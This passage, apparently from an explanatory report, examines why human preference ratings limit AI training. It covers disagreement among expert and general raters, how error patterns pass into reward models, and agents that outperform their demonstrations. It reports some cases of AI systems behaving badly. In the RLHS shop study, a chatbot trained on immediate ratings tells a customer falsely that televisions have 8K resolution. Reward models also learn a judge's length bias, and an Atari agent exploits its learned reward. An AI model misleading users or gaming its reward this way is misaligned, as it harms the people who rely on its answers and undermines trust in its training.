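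With prompted models, the two groups disagreed about which writing was better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to the trained readers' choices would score the AI prose about 1.0 point below the human prose, and one fitted to the general readers' choices would score it about 0.3 points above. Training on the trained readers' scores would push a model away from its usual style, while training on the general readers' scores would reinforce it. The size of the effect is uncertain, because nobody trained a model on these choices and in practice training mostly compares a model's answers with one another. But a developer who hired only general readers could not have told from the ratings that anything was wrong.

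*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons readers gave, using the same 28 writers and a smaller group of 131 general readers. The general readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. The trained writers commented more on narrative voice, imagery and what a passage revealed about its characters. David Foster Wallace is known for long sentences, but one general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of him were "unbearably long".

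After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's prose. An AI detector that had identified 97% of the prompted passages caught only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés had accounted for about 16% of the link between sounding like AI and losing with trained readers, but almost none of it after fine-tuning. The trained readers also agreed more closely about quality than before, although the AI won only 58% of their votes. They often agreed on which passage was better, whether it was the human's or the AI's.

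The result for fine-tuned models rests on only 30 AI passages, since the researchers compared each one with three human passages. The models also improved by imitating books, so the result does not show that ratings could have produced the same improvement. It does weaken the idea that trained readers are a fixed and reliable standard. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told the writers which passages they had preferred, several lost confidence in their own judgement. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and passed over something more original.

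### Ignorance and differing values

Raters who disagree because they lack knowledge should agree more when they get more information or time, and someone who knows the answer can show the others their mistake. If they disagree because they have different values, they may understand each other completely and still not change their minds, and each should usually make the same choice when shown the same pair again.

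The literary study probably contains both kinds of disagreement. Whether a passage resembles David Foster Wallace's writing is close to a factual question, and anyone who rates the resemblance lower because the sentences are long has made a mistake. The general readers barely agreed with one another on this question for the prompted passages, while the trained readers' kappa was 0.58, which suggests that the general readers lacked the knowledge to answer it. When the question is whether the passage is good, however, a reader who wants prose that is easy to follow is not wrong to say so.

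Choosing experts as raters can remove the first kind of disagreement and leave the second. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other mental-health problems. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the answer set out the limits of what an AI can do. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

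Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers conventionally regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Agreement about the AI's limits was worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa that also works for scales) of −0.203. Raters disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide and least about answers on attention-deficit disorder.

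Interviews showed that the psychiatrists applied different standards. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and passed most answers that could not. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. Expert C put more weight on the user's culture and circumstances. When scoring how answers handled the AI's limits, C gave high marks only to those that said outright that they came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C gave 92% of all answers a 2 on that factor. Expert A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

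Jafari and colleagues doubt that more preparation would have solved this. Longer discussion might have led the three to agree by making their judgments less independent, and it could not have found a correct answer if there was none. Averaging has a similar problem. If A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, the average is 3, which neither believes is right.

These figures probably overstate how much the three would disagree in preference training. Both measures count a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same winner of two answers. Strictness does not explain all of the disagreement, though. On the factor where C gave nearly every answer a 2, C would have seen most pairs as tied, while A would often have seen a winner. The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, and none rated an answer twice, so it cannot show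 how consistently each would apply the same standard.

Some disagreements that look like differences in values may also rest on unknown facts. Expert B thought that a safe but cold answer could make someone close the chat and not try again. Researchers could test this prediction by following users. How much risk to accept to reach more people is a question of values, but the psychiatrists might have disagreed less about that too if they had known how large the risk was. They could not learn this from a single answer because, as Expert A pointed out, reassurance that feels supportive today might delay someone's treatment for years.

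## Judgements made before the consequences are known

The psychiatrists could not tell from a chatbot's reply what would happen to the person who followed it. Raters face the same problem with plans, research proposals and product recommendations, because the value of these depends on consequences that come after the rating. The rating is therefore a forecast, which expertise can improve but may not make reliable.

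### The recipe and the cake

Silver and Sutton illustrate the difference with a cake. An expert who reads the recipe and scores it is prejudging. Someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is also giving a human judgement, but this one is a grounded reward because it measures something the recipe caused. Silver and Sutton also count as grounded a person's report of tiredness after exercise or pain from a headache.

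The expert has to predict what the recipe will produce and how much the eater will enjoy it. An experienced baker will probably do well with familiar recipes and worse with strange ones, and a recipe better than any she knows is likely to look strange. The eater doesn't need to know anything about baking, so her ignorance of it doesn't limit how good the recipes can become.

Grounded reports have weaknesses too. They cover only what the person has experienced so far. A patient can report that her headache has gone, but not that the drug is slowly damaging her liver. A result can also have other causes. A cake may be dry because of the oven rather than the recipe, so a fair test of the recipe requires baking it several times. Each baking takes far more work than reading the recipe.

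### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Research ideas allow a direct test of prejudgement, because experts can score an idea, carry it out and score it again. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas about prompting language models without knowing whether each idea came from a human researcher or an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They rated the AI ideas as more novel. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones.

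The researchers chose topics they knew, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned them ideas from those topics without revealing the source. They could change experimental details but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up the results in a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, also unaware of the ideas' source, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

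| Measure | Human ideas: before, after | Change | AI ideas: before, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. A reward based on the first scores would have trained a model to write more ideas like the AI's, even though their advantage disappeared once researchers tried them.

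It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. When Si and colleagues treated every review as a separate data point, the human ideas did significantly better on every measure in the table except novelty. But several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. When Si and colleagues averaged each project's reviews first, none of the differences was significant.

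The first reviewers often assumed that the proposed method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and said that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments, almost all reviewers considered the results, and they also noticed weak comparisons and high computing requirements that the first group had overlooked.

Part of the drop came from changes made to the ideas during execution. Six of the AI ideas called for human evaluators, but the people carrying them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. A plan to recruit native speakers had been a major reason for one idea's high excitement score. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

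The early scores were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would turn out better. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between early and later scores was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. With only 24 ideas, chance could plausibly produce any correlation between about −0.40 and 0.40, so the negative figure does not show that exciting ideas turn out worse. The early scores may still modestly predict success.

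The sample is small and covers only one kind of research. The final scores are still expert opinions, although the experts had results to look at by then. The AI system is old by current standards, so the study is better evidence about how hard it is to judge untested ideas than about the quality of ideas from today's models.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. In the second game, the placement of AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the experts watching. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, gave the English commentary. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a viewer's account of the broadcast, Redmond first thought that someone had transmitted the move wrongly, and named a "more normal move" elsewhere on the board.

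The move "really took me by surprise", Redmond said the next day in the American Go E-Journal, and he was fairly sure it had surprised Lee too. One of AlphaGo's programmers had looked in the program's files and found that it gave the move odds of about one in ten thousand, which Google later explained as the chance that a human would play it. Redmond said the move was at the edge of AlphaGo's search, and that the program chose it only after analysing how the game might continue.

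Suppose a panel of commentators had supplied the reward at that moment, and nine out of ten had preferred Redmond's more normal move. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the normal move would score about 2.2 points higher. With the KL penalty's β set to 1, training would divide the probability of move 37 relative to the normal move by nine. A program that already gave the move a very low probability would have learned to play it even less often, and would have had fewer chances to learn where it led.

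AlphaGo won the game, but that alone does not show that move 37 was good. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Demis Hassabis called move 37 critical to the win, but as the head of DeepMind he was not a neutral judge. AlphaGo chose the move based on its analysis and what it had learned from a very large number of earlier games.

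The experts' opinions changed once they saw the consequences. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a log of the match, quotes Redmond calling the second game "beautiful" and "innovative". Two games later, the Korean commentator Song Taegon said that players were rethinking moves they had once considered bad. A panel asked then might have rewarded move 37, and would probably have been more open to similar moves.

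Experts' doubts can also be correct. In the fourth game, commentators called AlphaGo's move 79 a mistake, and AlphaGo lost. Rewarding a model for surprising experts would be no better than rewarding it for pleasing them. Someone has to play the surprising moves to find out which ones are good.

### How well people and models predict results

Experts who judge untested work may help a model improve even if their forecasts are not very accurate, as long as they do better than chance and do not all make the same mistakes.

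Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts in language processing to compare pairs of ideas from published AI papers and predict which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics, and took a majority vote among the five. The vote was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs, which is no better than chance.

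Forty-five pairs are too few to establish that the experts had no skill. The result is compatible with a true accuracy from about a third to nearly two-thirds, and the researchers describe these pairs as a challenging subset. The experts also had little shared opinion to pool. Each one agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time on average, but five people guessing at random would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. They did share one noticeable weakness, as they were often misled by ideas that used complex mathematics but had not worked.

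GPT-4.1 did better after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of the full test of 1,585. Without the fine-tuning, it did no better than guessing. On 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, the fine-tuned system scored 63.6%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs of ideas with known benchmark results.

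These systems judge an idea before anyone has tried it, but they learned to do so from how earlier ideas turned out. Judges can therefore get better at judging ideas in advance when they receive feedback on the results, but human raters in preference training seldom receive it.

More recent models can predict some results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how a proposed change to a machine-learning program would affect its score. They compared the predictions with the measured results of 269 changes across eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. That figure may overstate how well it would judge real research proposals, because the researchers had requested that half of the changes make the score worse.

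Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing its top-ranked idea would yield about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. But reliability varied by task. The same statistic was 94% for a program that classified toxic comments and 39% for one that identified dog breeds.

All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show this pattern unless it could predict every result exactly, because it cannot tell in advance which promising ideas will be exceptional. The pattern is therefore not necessarily a fault in the models, as Bansal and colleagues treat it. For a given prediction, Opus 5.5 actually tended to overestimate slightly. Going by the figures from Bansal and colleagues,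 a predicted gain of one standard deviation went with an actual gain of about 0.8. A judge can thus be right on average and still underrate the best ideas, which supports part of Silver and Sutton's argument.

Judges can also prefer a polished description to a tested idea. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, took 26 ideas that researchers had developed through experiments and paired each with an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten of the 26 pairs, and letting the judge look up related papers did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but nobody had tested them, so the judge had no way to tell.

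These errors matter less if developers use the forecast only to decide which ideas to test first, because the results can correct it. Testing a few low-rated ideas as well gives unusual ones some chance of being shown to work. If developers use the forecast itself as the reward, there are no test results to correct it.

### Ratings given after the outcome

Developers can also keep the human rater and move the rating to a later point. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared the two kinds of feedback in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which products have it. The researchers scored the outcome as follows:

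- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the product lacks the feature;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays $400 when a suitable television costs $300 therefore scores 0.75.

One study trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. It then recruited 200 people online, who each used one of the chatbots and gave one rating before learning the outcome and another afterwards.

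| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, customers were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots. Some of the first chatbot's answers were false. For example, it told one customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Customers could not check these answers during the conversation, and more shopping experience would not have helped them much. Once they knew what they had bought, they could easily recognise a bad purchase.

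People took part only in the final test. During training, a language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome can help even when it is inaccurate. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, but this doesn't help if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. This removes a reason to mislead, though an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice. It is easy to look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but simulating the result of a research project would require the kind of forecast that Wen and colleagues' experts found difficult.

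Waiting for real outcomes avoids that problem but can take a lot of work. Carrying out a research idea took 103 hours in Si and colleagues' study. At that rate, testing one idea for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would take about 3.4 million hours, or a year's work for some 1,700 people.

Silver and Sutton propose getting more from a small amount of human feedback by combining it with automatic measurements. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and her occasional reports of satisfaction would adjust how much each measurement counts. This suits goals for which useful measurements are available every day. It would help less with the psychiatrists' problem, where the harm from a reassuring answer might take years to appear.

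## How raters' errors pass into the reward

When outcomes take years to appear, developers have to train on judgements that are sometimes wrong. The harm depends less on how often raters err than on whether their errors follow a pattern. Random errors tend to cancel out across judgements, but those that raters share become part of what the model is trained to do.

### Three simplified judges

Let q be the true quality of an output. Suppose the quality of a model's outputs follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an output at 1 is better than about 84% of them. Three imaginary judges score these outputs:

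- The noisy judge sees the quality plus a random error, so the score is q + e. The error also has a standard deviation of 1.
- The capped judge sees no differences above a level c, so the score is min(q, c). With c = 1, outputs at 1.2 and 3 both score 1.
- The biased judge adds a bonus for length, so the score is q + 2f, where f is the length in standard deviations. Suppose longer answers are usually worse because of padding, with a correlation of −0.6 between length and quality.

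In best-of-n selection, the model draws n outputs and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. The table gives the average true quality of the selected output.

| Judge | 1 draw | 16 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| Noisy | 0 | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| Capped | 0 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| Biased | 0 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

With a noisy judge, the model improves 71% as much as it would with a perfect judge, however many outputs it draws. The judge's errors slow the model's improvement but do not limit how far it can improve.

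With 16 draws, the capped judge does better than the noisy one, but it then stops improving because it chooses at random among the outputs above 1, whose average quality is 1.53. Under this discernment limit, the average can still be somewhat above c, because the judge does not penalise excellent outputs.

With the biased judge, drawing more outputs lowers the quality of the one it picks. Its pick from 16 draws is about one and a half standard deviations longer than average. If length were unrelated to quality, the same judge would still raise quality by 0.79 with 16 draws. When the correlation between length and quality is −0.6, selection lowers quality once the judge's weight on length exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

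A reward model trained on these judges' comparisons would learn some of their errors but not others. When two outputs are one standard deviation apart, the noisy judge picks the better one 76% of the time. Its errors can't be predicted from the text, so with enough comparisons the reward model's scores follow true quality. The capped judge chooses at random between outputs above c, so the reward model learns to score them equally. The biased judge's preference for length is easy to predict from the text, so the reward model learns it along with quality.

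### The cost of a noisy judge

For a noisy judge, a simple formula gives the improvement from best-of-n selection:

expected gain = ρ × (expected maximum of n draws)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* proves the formula for the case where quality and scores jointly follow a bell curve (a joint Gaussian distribution). With both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, quality splits into two parts:

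q = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) z

The first part depends on the score s. The second, z, is independent of s, so it still averages zero in the output with the highest score. That leaves ρ times the expected highest score, which is about 1.77 for 16 draws. The noisy judge's correlation ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which gives the 1.25 in the table.

In a simulation with 20,000 trials per setting, the results stayed within 0.011 standard deviations of the formula's predictions. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated judges were designed to meet the formula's assumptions.

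The formula also shows how many extra draws can make up for a judge's noise. The noisy judge needs just under 100 draws to match a perfect judge with 16. The paper's shortcut, n raised to the power 1/ρ², gives 256, and the researchers found that it greatly overstates the number needed at realistic numbers of draws.

The same paper states that a model "cannot climb above the discrimination ability of its judge", but its own formula does not support this. The expected maximum keeps growing as n increases, though very slowly, so any judge with a correlation above zero can in principle select outputs of any quality the model can produce. The paper acknowledges that the formula predicts a slowed climb. The statement does fit the capped judge, which violates the bell-curve assumption.

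A high correlation does not rule out a cap. On the starting outputs, the capped judge's scores correlate at 0.97 with true quality because only 16% of the outputs are above c. The formula would predict a gain of 3.15 from 1,000 draws, about twice the real gain. Developers who test raters on a model's current outputs could therefore find them almost perfect and still soon reach a limit.

Real judges can do better or worse than the formula predicts. In the paper's program-writing test, a learned judge with a correlation of about 0.50 delivered only 32% of what a perfect judge would have. An AI judge of computer code with a correlation of only 0.12 delivered 74%, since the judge only has to rank good programs at the top. If a judge occasionally makes very large errors, the outputs selected may mostly be ones it misjudged.

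### Training on faulty rewards

Training experiments show similar differences between kinds of error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (*Rate or Fate?*, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. Automatic tests checked whether each program was correct, and the researchers randomly changed some of the rewards. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

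| Correct programs rewarded | Incorrect programs rewarded | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever correct programs were more likely to earn a reward than incorrect ones, even when most correct programs earned no reward. It barely changed when the two were equally likely to earn one, and it almost stopped solving problems when incorrect programs were ten percentage points more likely to. The researchers had removed the KL penalty, which in their theory would have prevented a complete collapse.

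Their theory also predicts that noisy rewards eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones, as long as correct programs have the advantage and the model sometimes produces one. The experiment does not settle this, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind.

Rad and colleagues drew a fresh random error for each attempt, whereas a mistake in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on 12,769 mathematics problems whose answers were all wrong. Its accuracy was 8–10% below that of a model trained on correct answers, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Earlier researchers had reported much smaller losses, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers those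 researchers had treated as wrong were right.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

A smaller share of fixed errors seems to do much less harm. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers replaced, accuracy stayed close to normal in most settings. Similarly, Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong. A model can probably learn sound methods from the correctly labeled problems, but that would not help with a mistake that raters make on every problem of a certain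 kind.

### Pooling raters' judgements

Developers can reduce random errors by asking several people to judge the same output. The classic result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose raters choose between two options, each rater is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. The accuracy of a majority vote then rises as the group grows, approaching 100%.

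Taking a majority vote among raters magnifies whatever tendency they share. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is right 65% of the time, and that of 51 raters about 93%. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of 51 is right about 7% of the time.

Raters may not be independent even if they never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who see the same evidence or have learned the same methods tend to be right and wrong together. Suppose 80% of comparisons are ordinary and each rater gets them right 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, for instance because the worse answer sounds more expert, and each rater gets those right 20% of the time. Each rater is then right 60% of the time overall. If raters with that accuracy were independent, a panel of 51 deciding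 by majority would be right 93% of the time. But this panel will be right on nearly all the ordinary comparisons and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy will be about 80%, and adding more raters will not raise it further.

The larger panel still beats a single rater overall. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove more generally that, under more realistic assumptions, large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. On the misleading comparisons, however, the panel does worse than a single rater, because the majority almost never rewards the better answer, while a single rater sometimes would.

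A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

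Kohli's estimates for human annotators were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three datasets. They may be too high, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth, and a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Pooling can even help a model that only imitates people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. They did not give the models the rules of chess or the players' ratings.

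The models' strength depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely choice. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays each move as often as the training players did. Near 0, it almost always plays the most common move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a position and the rest split evenly among six blunders. A model trained on their moves plays the right move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and always plays it at a temperature near 0. But if 40% find the right move and 45% choose the same blunder, the model always plays that blunder at a temperature near 0.

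Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform its best teacher if every teacher is equally likely to supply each example. In the chess games, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by the engine Stockfish, by an average of about two percentage points per position. It helped most in a minority of positions, and in some the gain was more than five points.

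The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that its training games were not varied enough. In their account, a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In common positions, the moves were indeed less varied in the games with the higher rating limit. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only three models and no data on the many rare positions.

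In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent by design, and the researchers acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions. They found that a model can also surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know. The equivalent for ratings would be to send each question to raters who know the subject.

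These experiments support claims about ratings only by analogy, because the models pooled moves and statements, while preference training pools judgements. Pooling is less effective for ratings because the errors can't scatter. In chess, errors can spread across many moves, so the right move can be the most common with 40% of the vote. A comparison of two answers has only one wrong choice, so the right one needs more than half the votes.

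Another difference favours ratings, because preference training can reward an output that no rater would have produced, whereas a low-temperature imitator chooses the moves its teachers would most often have played. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement in their chess models as the removal of errors and say that it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### What comparisons leave out

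Even raters who never make a mistake may not provide enough information, because a comparison shows which output is better but not by how much. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) illustrates the problem with a model that has three ways of answering but cannot tell three kinds of question apart, so it must answer them all the same way. The numbers below fit the paper's example.

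| True quality | Approach A | Approach B | Approach C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

Approach C is the best choice overall, but it never comes first. If perfect raters compare every pair of answers, A wins four of its six comparisons, C wins three and B wins two. Standard preference training therefore favours A. The comparisons do not record that A only narrowly beats C on the first two questions and fails completely on the third.

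Zhao and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects every training method that learns only from comparisons. For any such method and any starting model, there is some goal on which the trained model falls far short of the best that training could have achieved. The shortfall is a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of approaches available to the model. More comparisons do not help, because the proof already allows an unlimited number without errors. The theorem describes the worst case and does not show how often real goals are like this.

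Disagreement among real raters can restore some of the missing information. If 52% prefer A to C on the first question and 95% prefer C to A on the third, the difference on the third is probably larger. The Bradley–Terry formula relies on this inference. Zhao and colleagues reply that the inference works only if disagreement depends on the size of the difference in a known way, which developers usually cannot check. They also prove that the problem remains under a variant of the formula in which the odds of winning are proportional to quality itself.

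A few scores can help a great deal. Raters could say how much better the preferred answer is, as Llama 2's annotators did, or flag especially bad answers. Zhao and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on voting, show that the number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of approaches. The scores still have to reflect true quality, and raters may use the same scale differently, as the psychiatrists did.

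The researchers suspect that comparisons discourage reasoning models from backtracking, or going back to check or revise earlier steps. Backtracking often wastes time on a single problem but can prevent mistakes across many. For 50 problems, the researchers paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose as a human rater would. Gemini preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. But the test left out problems where the direct answer is wrong, which are the ones where backtracking is most useful. A rater who could recognise the error would prefer the backtracking answer on those problems, and the effect on training would depend on how often they came up.

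## Whether a reward model can rank outputs better than any it was trained on

A policy that improves during preference training soon produces outputs better than any that raters have compared. The reward model still has to score these outputs, so further progress depends on whether it can rank them correctly.

Suppose the best outputs in the training comparisons have quality q₀. The reward model has to score outputs above q₀ higher than the ones in the training comparisons, and it also has to rank these new outputs correctly against each other. If it gives them all the same high score, the policy stalls, as it did under the capped judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training outputs and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's outputs.

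Raters may be able to judge the better outputs but not have seen them yet. In that case, the limit comes from the data rather than the raters' judgment, and new comparisons can raise it.

A reward model can correctly rank answers better than any in its training data if it has learned features that track quality at every level. For example, if it has learned to detect factual mistakes, it can give a high score to an answer with fewer mistakes than any it was trained on. But some features track quality only over a limited range. Suppose an answer's quality is 6L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. Answers of 100, 200 and 300 words then have qualities of 5, 8 and 9. If raters compare only these, they always prefer the longer answer, and a reward model that measures only length predicts every choice correctly. It will also score a 500-word answer above all of them, although that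 answer's quality is only 5.

The comparisons may also lack examples of the qualities that make an output excellent. If none of the answers has an original idea, the raters' choices cannot show how much they value originality.

### Agents that outperform their demonstrations

The clearest evidence that a reward model can rank outputs better than any it was trained on comes from video games and simulated robots. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model to give higher total scores to clips from higher-ranked demonstrations. A new agent then practises to raise that score without further human feedback.

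The demonstrations came from partly trained agents. For each of eight Atari games, the researchers ranked 12 demonstrations by their true scores and hid the on-screen score from the reward model. In a separate test, paid online workers watched the same demonstrations in pairs and chose the better performance. The researchers took the most common of six answers for each pair, which left 54 to 59 usable comparisons per game.

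| Game | Best demonstration | Agent, true ranking | Agent, workers' ranking | Accuracy of workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

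With the true rankings, the agents beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. These figures somewhat overstate the agents' typical performance, because each comes from the best of three training runs.

The researchers also tested the reward models directly, on recordings of play much better than the demonstrations. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the predicted rewards still followed the true scores. The match was weaker in the other three games. In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly won. In Hero, where the player must find a way through a maze, the agent scored nothing. In Qbert, the agent got its enormous score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. An agent can therefore beat its demonstrations even when the reward model's ranking does not extend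 well to better play.

The workers' rankings were good enough for the agents to beat the best demonstration in five games. In Beam Rider, the agent scored 2.6 times as much as the best demonstration, even though only 63% of the comparisons were right. The agent failed in Enduro, where 59% were right. Agents also failed in Pong and Hero with more accurate rankings, so accuracy was not the only thing that mattered.

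T-REX produced mixed results on the simulated robots, whose task was to move forward as fast as possible. For Hopper, the best of the nine worst demonstrations covered a distance of 3.7, while T-REX's agent covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 of an agent trained on the true reward. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the best of 40 demonstrations covered 54.6, but T-REX's agent covered only 7.3.

HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, crawled in the nine worst demonstrations, and the best of these covered a distance of 12.5. The new agent covered 46.9 by crawling faster, while an agent trained on the true reward covered 199.1. This suggests that the reward model learned from the ranking that faster crawling was better, which was enough to beat the demonstrations but not to lead the agent to a much better way of moving.

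In a second paper, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a condition that guarantees improvement on the average demonstration:

best possible return − average demonstrated return > d + 2ε / (1 − γ)

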